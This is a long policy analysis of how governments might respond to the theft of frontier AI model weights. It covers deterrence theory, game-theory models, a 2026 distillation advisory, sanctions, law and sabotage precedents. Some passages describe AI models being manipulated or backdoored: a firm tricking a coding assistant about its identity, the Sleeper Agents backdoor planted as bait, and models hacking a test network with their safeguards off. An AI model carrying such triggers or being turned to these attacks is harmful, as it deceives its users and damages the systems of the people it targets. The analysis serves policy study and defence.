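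Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country watching a rival race towards superintelligence is threatened whether the rival loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which may let it dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, for example by covertly degrading its training runs or attacking its data centres. A state that expects this response should not begin the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already in this situation, and that they could make it safer by agreeing on how each side would escalate, letting others see into their data centres, and building them far from cities. They point out that serious people have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States considered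 crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

MAIM depends on states seeing a rival's build-up in time to deter it, the same condition that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's theory. A secret theft fits this condition poorly because, if it succeeds, the victim learns of the rival's gain only afterward, when a threat can no longer prevent it.

#### Would a theft count as a bid for dominance?

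MAIM is supposed to deter an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". On an ordinary reading, a trailing state that steals the leading model is not making such a bid, because the theft leaves two states with the same model. If the leader then attacked to restore its lead, the leader would look more like the state bidding for dominance. For the trailing state, theft is an alternative to sabotage, since both stop the leader from getting too far ahead.

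The victim could still have a reason to attack if the thief had more chips, used the model in a crash programme to build superintelligence, or removed its safety measures and ran it carelessly. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the loss of control over an AI as a threat to every state, so the victim could justify sabotage on those grounds even if the thief was still behind. But the victim would be using the same model for the same kind of research, so the thief could make the same accusation.

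Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the protection of weights mainly as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, not as a matter between superpowers. But protecting weights from terrorists conflicts with leaving projects open to rival states. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of security (SL5) as a policy for people who favour MAIM, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks rather than missiles. If Chinese intelligence could get into a laboratory to watch or sabotage its work, it could also steal the weights. Leaving laboratories open in this way would therefore allow the thefts that, on this argument, may reduce the need for attacks, though a victim might not see it that way.

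#### The critics and the reply

RAND published a critique of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in the month the proposal appeared. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block the strike. Each side would also watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start the war that the threats were supposed to prevent.

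Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

Delaney's survey gives several answers to the objections, drawing on a later reply to the critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. A threat can deter without a clear red line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if there were no risk of that. States can also reveal their limits as they go, starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse. As for the number of targets, compute is currently concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage.

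Those answers explain how sabotage might begin better than why it would stop at a tolerable level. They also fit the slow build-up of a large project better than a theft. The leading state can respond to early, minor sabotage by slowing its project. A state that has already stolen the weights has no easy way to comply because it cannot undo the theft, and small attacks give it warning to hide its copies.

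Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will constrain the United States into three steps. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American programme by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Successful theft mainly affects the second step. If it halved that step's probability, the result would fall to about 13%.

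#### Gradual progress and resilience

Mazarr's alternative depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, power shifts only a little each year and Powell's mechanism seldom operates. A theft complicates this because it lets a trailing state gain many of the leader's small advances at once. But the trailing state would still need time to apply them to weapons and factories, which gives the victim time to respond without a war.

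On that basis, Mazarr recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep up their own research and intelligence, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt. The promise faces the same commitment problem, and Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to be enough, so the proposal depends mostly on resilience. A country that can withstand whatever a stronger rival does has less to fear from the rival's rise, which in the formula means a smaller increase from p₁ to p₂. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

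### RAND's models of the race

Researchers at RAND have also built formal models of the race itself. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between careful and hurried development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either hurries, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing a hurried one has a chance *x* of getting there first, which is below one half. Both countries hurry, whatever the other does, if

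(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both were careful, but each gains by hurrying. If the left side is smaller than *c*, mutual caution is also stable, and the countries then have to trust each other enough to choose it.

Abraham and colleagues do not include theft or an option to attack, but they mention that an advantage for the second country could change the game. Theft can create such an advantage by raising B. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. The left side is 16, so both countries hurry. If the loser could steal the winner's model and B rose to 60, the left side would be 8, and mutual caution would become possible. Countries have less reason to race for a model that a rival can easily steal. This supports the stabilising argument, but only for theft that both sides expect before they race. It doesn't settle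 what a government should do if it has already won the race and then discovers a theft.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes attacks and reaches a more pessimistic result. Its first game is also a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

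The finding about repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate, since each can punish the other later for cheating. Abraham and colleagues explain that this may work badly for AGI because, if its arrival ends the game, the loser may have no later chance to punish cheating. They also note that punishment requires a country to detect the cheating, which a careful thief would try to prevent.

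Root finds conditions for cooperation when the game includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous models to others. A theft could make those dangers easier to see. If one state's spies could steal the model, another state's might too, and the thief would have as much reason as the victim to keep its copy from spreading further.

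## Accusations, penalties and restraint

A government that decides against attacking the thief can protest in private, accuse it in public, prosecute the people involved, impose sanctions, restrict the thief's supply of chips or open talks. None of these brings the weights back, but some could make the copy less useful, and others might discourage the next theft or keep the dispute from spreading to places like Taiwan.

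A private protest is the quickest and easiest response. An envoy could tell the thief's government what the victim knows and ask for steps it can take without admitting anything, such as leaving the model's safety measures in place and guarding the file against criminals and third countries. The thief would probably want to guard the file anyway. But a private complaint does the thief no harm, so it would do little to prevent another attempt unless the victim attached a threat.

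### The accusation of September 2026

The closest real case to a public accusation of weight theft concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

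According to the agencies, the companies used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that disguise who is asking the questions. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported that a White House official had already made this charge in public in July. The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got this way.

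Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. It later updated both of its models, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the dates as printed are impossible. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. These errors don't undermine the central charge, since American developers had separately traced such campaigns through their own records. But if a document meant to justify retaliation for a stolen model contained similar errors, the accused government would use them to dispute the accusation.

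China did not address the evidence. Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a republished CNN story, quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the talk of distillation a "deliberate attack on China's development". The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and suggested the two countries cooperate more. A state accused of stealing weights would probably respond similarly, whether or not it was guilty.

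The advisory was useful mainly because the distillation was still going on. The agencies advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they find. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and stopped users from editing a conversation's history, because such editing had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. None of these defences would hinder a thief that runs the model on its own machines. After a weight theft, publicity would have to influence third parties, for instance by persuading foreign data centres to refuse the thief's business.

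### Charges, sanctions and chips

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the advisory by writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms' distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is a trade blacklist, and American suppliers need a licence to export to the companies on it.

Washington had been reluctant to use that list. In June, Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A committee of several departments had approved the additions the year before. Five weeks after the September advisory, Zhou found that the government had still not listed anyone over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case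 for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still called for the listings and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved unanimously in April, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The sanctions that the United States did impose, on 19 October, concerned a more conventional theft of trade secrets by an employee. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan and claimed that it could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Ding in 2024 and that a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A judge then threw out the espionage counts, which require proof of intent to benefit a foreign government,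 and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), freezes any property of the MiraclePlus funds that is within American reach and bars Americans from most dealings with them, including significant investments in their shares or debt. Beijing called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

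Such sanctions would have little effect on an intelligence service that had stolen a model, because it doesn't borrow from American banks. They could hurt a company that the service asked to run the model. By targeting Zhisuan's investors, Washington also gave investors in other companies a reason to ask where a surprisingly good product came from. This pressure would work best on firms with customers and shareholders abroad, and worst on a company like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, which the state had already absorbed.

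Criminal charges have a similar weakness, because they cannot reach hackers who stay in their own country. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and none of them has stood trial. Charges can still remove an insider from the laboratory and deter others, and a trial puts evidence on the public record.

Restricting chips does more, because a thief still needs them after the theft. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires Chinese companies to have licences to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Its effects give some idea of what a chip penalty could do, although it wasn't presented as a punishment for distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot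 expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Better safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

If each Moonshot release is an equal step forward, doubling the time between releases halves the company's pace. Suppose the same happened to a thief that had caught up with the leader by stealing its model and would otherwise have advanced at half the leader's pace. After six months, the thief would be four and a half months behind instead of three, which is a substantial penalty for a measure that causes no damage or deaths.

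The estimate is also optimistic. A government would probably run a stolen model on chips at home, where the new rule doesn't apply, although companies that lost their overseas chips would compete with it for domestic ones. Developers also adapt. In the same month, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights that it says matches others three or four times as large. A threat works only while the government making it still has something to withhold. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the American government and American laboratories. If weights were stolen now, Washington could still block the remaining chip sales and add companies to the Entity List, but it has already used some of its leverage on lesser offences. It could regain some by offering to relax the rules in return for limits on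 how the thief uses the model.

### Talks in the same month

The US government was preparing to negotiate with China while it was accusing Chinese companies. On 16 September, eight days after the advisory, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Four days later he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Those talks did not cover chip export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

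Xi Jinping then came to Washington on a state visit, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints their statements side by side. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

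An accusation of large-scale copying did not stop the two governments from agreeing to talk less than three weeks later. Both wanted a successful summit, and the advisory accused companies, so Beijing could deny any part in the matter. The White House had also made the same complaint in April, so neither government had just discovered that a lead was gone. But a US president who learned just before a state visit that China had America's best unreleased model might cancel the visit.

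If the channel survived the discovery, the victim could use it to explain that ships moving towards Taiwan were a warning and not the start of an attack, or to say which uses of the model it would not tolerate. The thief could give assurances about guarding the weights while still denying that it had them. These exchanges would be easier if officials had already agreed that a theft counts as an incident. China has an obvious reason to resist such a definition, and the United States may have one too if its own agencies want access to Chinese models.

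China has also used the dialogue as an argument against penalties. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that on 21 October the commerce ministry objected to the trade-secret sanctions and to an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI. The ministry urged Washington to revoke the measures and make good use of the dialogue instead. A government that wanted both to punish a weight theft and to keep talking could expect to hear this argument often.

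### The personnel records and the 2015 agreement

The United States and China had gone through a similar sequence eleven years earlier. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. It then found that the hackers also had background-check files on 21.5 million people, including details of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally accused it.

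Clapper openly explained the restraint to Congress. He said the theft was intelligence collection of a kind the United States also carried out, and he objected to calling it an attack. The stolen records, like stolen weights, could not be retrieved, and the government concentrated on limiting the damage. The agency's director resigned, and the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution because China could compare the stolen files with lists of embassy staff.

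The administration responded more harshly to the theft of trade secrets. That August, officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from it. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington, and on 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The agreement did not cover spying on governments, so it would not have applied to the theft of the personnel records.

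Evidence on whether China kept its word is mixed. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that Chinese hackers tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the agreement, starting the very next day. FireEye, another security company, found in June 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, well before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the earlier public exposure of Chinese hackers. Some intrusions may also have gone undetected, because the work passed from the military to more careful hackers associated with China's civilian intelligence ministry. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and the next month American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked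 to that ministry with stealing from dozens of companies.

The agreement probably reduced commercial theft for about two years, more than most critics expected. A two-year pause in attempts to steal frontier models would matter a great deal at the present speed of AI research. But the threat of sanctions seems to have produced the promise, and later American governments would have had to maintain that threat for the promise to hold.

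The theft of a frontier model could also fall on either side of the line that Obama and Xi drew in 2015. The model's weights are a trade secret worth billions, and a thief who used them to sell chatbots would clearly be breaking the 2015 promise. A government that stole the same weights to break into foreign military networks could say it was doing what Clapper had described. One copy could serve both purposes, and an outsider would struggle to prove which one the thief intended.

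### What the law permits

International law favours restraint. Under the UN Charter a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. Lawyers judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, and copying model weights injures nobody and leaves the developer's service running. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and nearly every government does it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, concludes that espionage does not in itself break international law, although the methods used may.

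The penalties described so far mostly need no legal excuse. A state can generally refuse to sell chips, expel diplomats or close its banks to foreign companies even if nobody has wronged it, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. Things change if the victim wants to break into the thief's machines to delete the copy. If that would normally be unlawful, the victim could try to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that answers another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001:

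- The target must be a state that is responsible for a breach of international law.
- The victim must ask it to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act before negotiating if its rights would otherwise be lost.
- The response must not involve force, and must be in proportion to the injury.
- Its purpose must be to make the other state comply, so it should be reversible where possible and end once the state has complied.

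A state whose model weights were stolen would have trouble showing both that the theft broke international law and that another state was responsible. If espionage itself is lawful, the victim has to argue that the way the thief got in was unlawful. France regards a state's unauthorised entry into French computer systems as a violation of its sovereignty, but Britain has argued that international law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. A state is responsible for hackers whom it directs or controls, so the "awareness" that American agencies alleged in September would not be enough to make China responsible. At most, it might support a claim that China had failed in a duty to stop harmful activity from its territory, and governments disagree about how far that duty extends to hacking.

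It is hard to judge whether a penalty is proportionate when nobody can measure the harm. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, to isolate what distillation adds to it, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The victim of a weight theft would be similarly unsure how much of its lead it had lost. If it demanded that the thief delete every copy, nobody could confirm that the thief had complied.

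A government that wanted to treat stolen weights as a special case could cite France's 2019 view that a cyberattack may amount to an armed attack if it causes considerable economic damage, though France had in mind events such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The government could also argue that it was defending itself against what the thief would do next, but when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon later, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

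The victim state's best legal argument may be necessity. A state can plead necessity without proving that the other state did anything wrong, which would help if the attribution were doubtful. It has to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Losing a technological lead is unlikely to qualify as such a peril, but a copy without safety measures that could help build a biological weapon, held on a badly protected server, might. Necessity would then justify disabling that copy, but not bombing the other state's data centres. The plea also fails if the victim state helped to cause the danger, so the accused state would argue that the developer had guarded the weights poorly.

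The law would not physically stop a president. It matters more for what allies would support and for the precedent the United States would set. If the United States declared that copying a model is an armed attack, other governments could apply the same rule to American spies.

### Would a government absorb this theft too?

The record so far suggests that states tolerate espionage. The United States did almost nothing in public about the loss of 21.5 million background files, and it responded to a distillation campaign by an entire foreign industry with an advisory, a threat and a dialogue. On this reading, a weight theft would lead to angry statements, a few indictments and tighter chip controls, and diplomats would be planning the next summit within a month.

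One could object that no earlier theft threatened a decisive lead. The personnel records were valuable to Chinese intelligence but did not change the balance of power, and distillation has let Chinese companies follow American ones more closely but not overtake them.

In the 1940s, Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on that design in August 1949, ending the American nuclear monopoly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, and Britain sentenced him to 14 years in prison. President Truman also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb that January, for reasons that went well beyond the spying. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, even though it had lost the most decisive lead in any weapon up to then.

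Truman learned how much the spies had given away only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and by the time officials discovered the theft of the personnel records, China already had everything it needed from them. In both cases it was too late to stop the thief from benefiting. A government that discovered the theft of a model within days, before the thief had it running properly, could still try to do so. The historical record is therefore fairly reassuring about thefts discovered late, but it is a much weaker guide to thefts discovered in time to act.

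Peaceful penalties are slow, so they are poorly suited to a theft that is discovered early. More than two years passed between the charges against Ding and the sanctions on his company, and DeepSeek had still not been added to the Entity List a year after officials approved its listing. DeepCent needs about a month to get its copy running well. A president who believed that estimate would probably protest and tighten the chip rules anyway, but would also ask what could be done within the month.

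## Sabotage and strikes against the thief's AI programme

A president who wanted to act within a month of the theft could order an attack to destroy the stolen copies, slow the computers that run them, corrupt the thief's research, or deter another theft. These aims can conflict, because a punishment deters only if the thief knows who inflicted it, but corrupting research does the most harm while the thief suspects nothing.

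### Destroying the copies

Destroying all but one copy of the stolen weights would achieve almost nothing. Suppose the thief hides each copy separately, and the victim has a 90% chance of finding and destroying any one of them. The chance of destroying them all is 59% if there are five copies and 12% if there are twenty, and the thief needs only one more drive to add another. The victim also couldn't confirm that it had succeeded, because a drive in a safe gives off no signal. It would have to keep planning as though the thief still had the model.

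Even bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of its data stored elsewhere. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data held only at two of these sites, but most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A state that had just stolen a rival's best model would probably take more care over its backups than an ordinary business.

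The victim's best chance to stop the thief comes while the thief is still copying the weights. A language model's calculation runs through every layer, so a thief who is missing a large part of the file can't use the rest as intended. If the transfer takes two months and the victim notices in the third week, it can cut the connection and try to wipe whatever has arrived. In *AI 2027* the transfer takes under two hours, which is too little time for the victim to do this.

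### Slowing the computers

The thief's computers are easier to attack than the drives that store the stolen weights because they are large, expensive and useful only while they run. An attacker could crash their software, interfere with their power or cooling, or introduce faults that force engineers to restart long training runs.

Dean estimated how well this kind of sabotage would work in *AI 2027*. The table compares these estimates with each side's hacking horizon, Dean's measure of hacking ability in hours of expert work.

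| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | American advantage | US slows China by | China slows US by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% | 5% |

The percentages are reductions in the other side's research multiplier. In a footnote's worked example, China holds the American multiplier to 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a 10% reduction, but the table gives 3%, which would make the undisturbed multiplier about 25.8. The American effect on China in the same month is 10%, so Dean may have read the wrong row. The error makes little difference to the story because OpenBrain is far ahead either way.

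Dean also asked the ten participants in the January 2025 workshop how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. They answered 23.2 times, which Dean treats as a range of roughly 10 to 50. If the advantage in the table grows at a steady rate between August and December, it reaches 23 in late October 2027. The president orders the cyberattacks in February, when the advantage is about 2.5, so the poll supports the scenario's account, in which the attacks do little damage.

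A 23-fold advantage also looks out of reach on recent evidence. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, that the length of hacking task the best models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 23-fold advantage would require a lead of 21 months. AISI found that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trailed the best models at hacking by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in later tests. A lead of six to ten months gives only a 2.4-fold to 4.4-fold advantage, and a theft would reduce it further. Newer models have exceeded this trend, though, and if the doubling time fell to two months, a nine-month lead would be enough.

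Dean equates an extra month of lead in three months with a slowdown of about a third. That is right for a rival that would otherwise keep up, but DeepCent would fall behind anyway. Without sabotage, its multiplier in December 2027 would be 333 instead of 200. If half of ordinary progress comes from better methods, as *AI 2027* assumes, DeepCent would advance at a third of OpenBrain's pace, taking three months to make the progress OpenBrain makes in one. The Americans could then gain an extra month in that time only by stopping DeepCent completely. The 40% slowdown cuts DeepCent's pace from 33% to 20% of OpenBrain's, which adds about four days a month to the American lead.

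A four-day delay would disappoint a president who wanted to regain a six-month lead. But the effect is large if the president is mainly concerned about what weapons DeepCent might invent, because AI research in December 2027 is so fast that the sabotage sets DeepCent back by more than five years of ordinary progress every month.

### Corrupting the research: the Farewell case

A saboteur who falsifies results can do more harm than one who crashes machines, because researchers build on results they trust. If a new training method depends on ten experimental findings, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupted, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. In Dean's forecast, both sides at first prefer covert attacks because a lasting bug can hold back the other's work for weeks or months.

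The United States tried to corrupt a rival's stolen technology in the early 1980s. Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB branch that collected Western technology, began passing documents to French intelligence in 1981 under the code name Farewell. The roughly 4,000 documents identified more than 200 officers collecting it abroad and showed what Moscow still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981. Gus Weiss, an official on the National Security Council staff, then proposed that the CIA let the Soviets obtain some of the items they wanted, altered to pass inspection and fail later.

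Weiss wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that doctored chips had reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines had gone into a gas pipeline, and bad plans had disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He was describing his own idea and didn't estimate how much time the Soviets lost, so the case is better evidence that the method is possible than that it is powerful.

The story that made the operation famous is disputed. In 2004 Thomas Reed, who had also worked for the National Security Council, wrote that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article doesn't mention an explosion. A former KGB chief for the region recalled only a smaller blast that year, which he blamed on poor construction, and the scholar Thomas Rid found no news reports from the time to support Reed's account.

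The Americans could doctor the goods because they knew in advance what the Soviets were looking for. A government that learns of a weight theft afterwards is too late to alter the file. With warning, the developer could leave a doctored model where the thief would find it, but the flaw would have to survive the thief's tests. This may be feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour.

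A doctored model might also cause unintended harm if the thief used it in a hospital or a weapon, and a thief who found the flaw might repair it and keep a working model.

False algorithmic secrets would be better bait. A thief can test a model in an afternoon, but may need an expensive training run to find out that a method doesn't work at scale. In *AI 2027*, American investigators catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain in August. Under Weiss's approach, they would instead leave the spy in place and give the spy plausible methods that waste DeepCent's scarce chips. The spy could easily pass on a false method, since it would take up no more than a kilobyte.

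### Stuxnet and the dispute over delay

Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-documented case of cyber sabotage against stolen strategic technology. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz with the IR-1 centrifuge, which was based on European designs that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It reached control systems that had no internet connection, probably on portable drives or contractors' computers.

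The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them within months.

People who have studied the attack disagree about how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, while other experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher on nuclear weapons, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious harm was inconclusive and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout.

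The damaged machines alone can't account for the higher estimate. If 1,000 of 9,000 equally productive centrifuges stood idle for six months, the plant would lose about three weeks of output. A delay of two years would have to come mostly from machines that Iran didn't install, or didn't dare to run, while it looked for the cause. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes undermining trust in the equipment as a key supporting part of the operation.

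Distrust could set back an AI programme more than the tampering itself. Researchers who feared false results might run every experiment twice, which would halve the number of different experiments their chips could handle. That would be a serious loss for a thief already short of chips. Out of the same fear, the researchers would also search for the saboteur's access and close it.

Stuxnet also took years to prepare. The attackers had to learn how the plant's equipment was arranged, and they had time because an enrichment programme develops slowly. To sabotage DeepCent in the month it needs to get its copy running well, American agencies would need to have broken into its data centre before the theft. They might have done so for ordinary espionage, but if they used that access for sabotage, they would risk losing their best way of finding out what the thief was doing with the model.

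### What AI changes

Sabotage with strategic effects is rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper by Sulmeyer (2026), gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict the effects of their operations, complex secrecy rules hinder them, and sophisticated attacks need more experts than they can assemble. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If so, an attacker targeting a Chinese data centre would still face much of the difficulty the Stuxnet team faced, because it would have to predict how damage to one system would affect the research.

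The evidence that AI can replace experts became much stronger on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest test network AISI had built. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain control of its research systems. AISI planted no weakness for them to find. The models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools.

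Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a network AISI had spent five months building, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. In April the best model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

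AISI's network was less well defended than a secret national project would be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, as they would be if a government ran the model. More importantly, the network had automated protection but no human or AI monitoring it. An important Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

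An intrusion's success can depend heavily on how alert the defenders are. In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA described simulated attacks in which its testers got into two organisations (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Staff at a water facility quickly noticed the testers and shut them out, but a government organisation received alerts and failed to act on them. DeepCent's defenders in *AI 2027* expect an American attack, so they would probably respond more like the water facility's staff.

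Real software is also harder for the models than AISI's network was. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real systems, the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for its predecessor, and on none of those rated elite (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). It succeeded on only 30% of those rated medium, so the ratings are a rough guide to difficulty at best.

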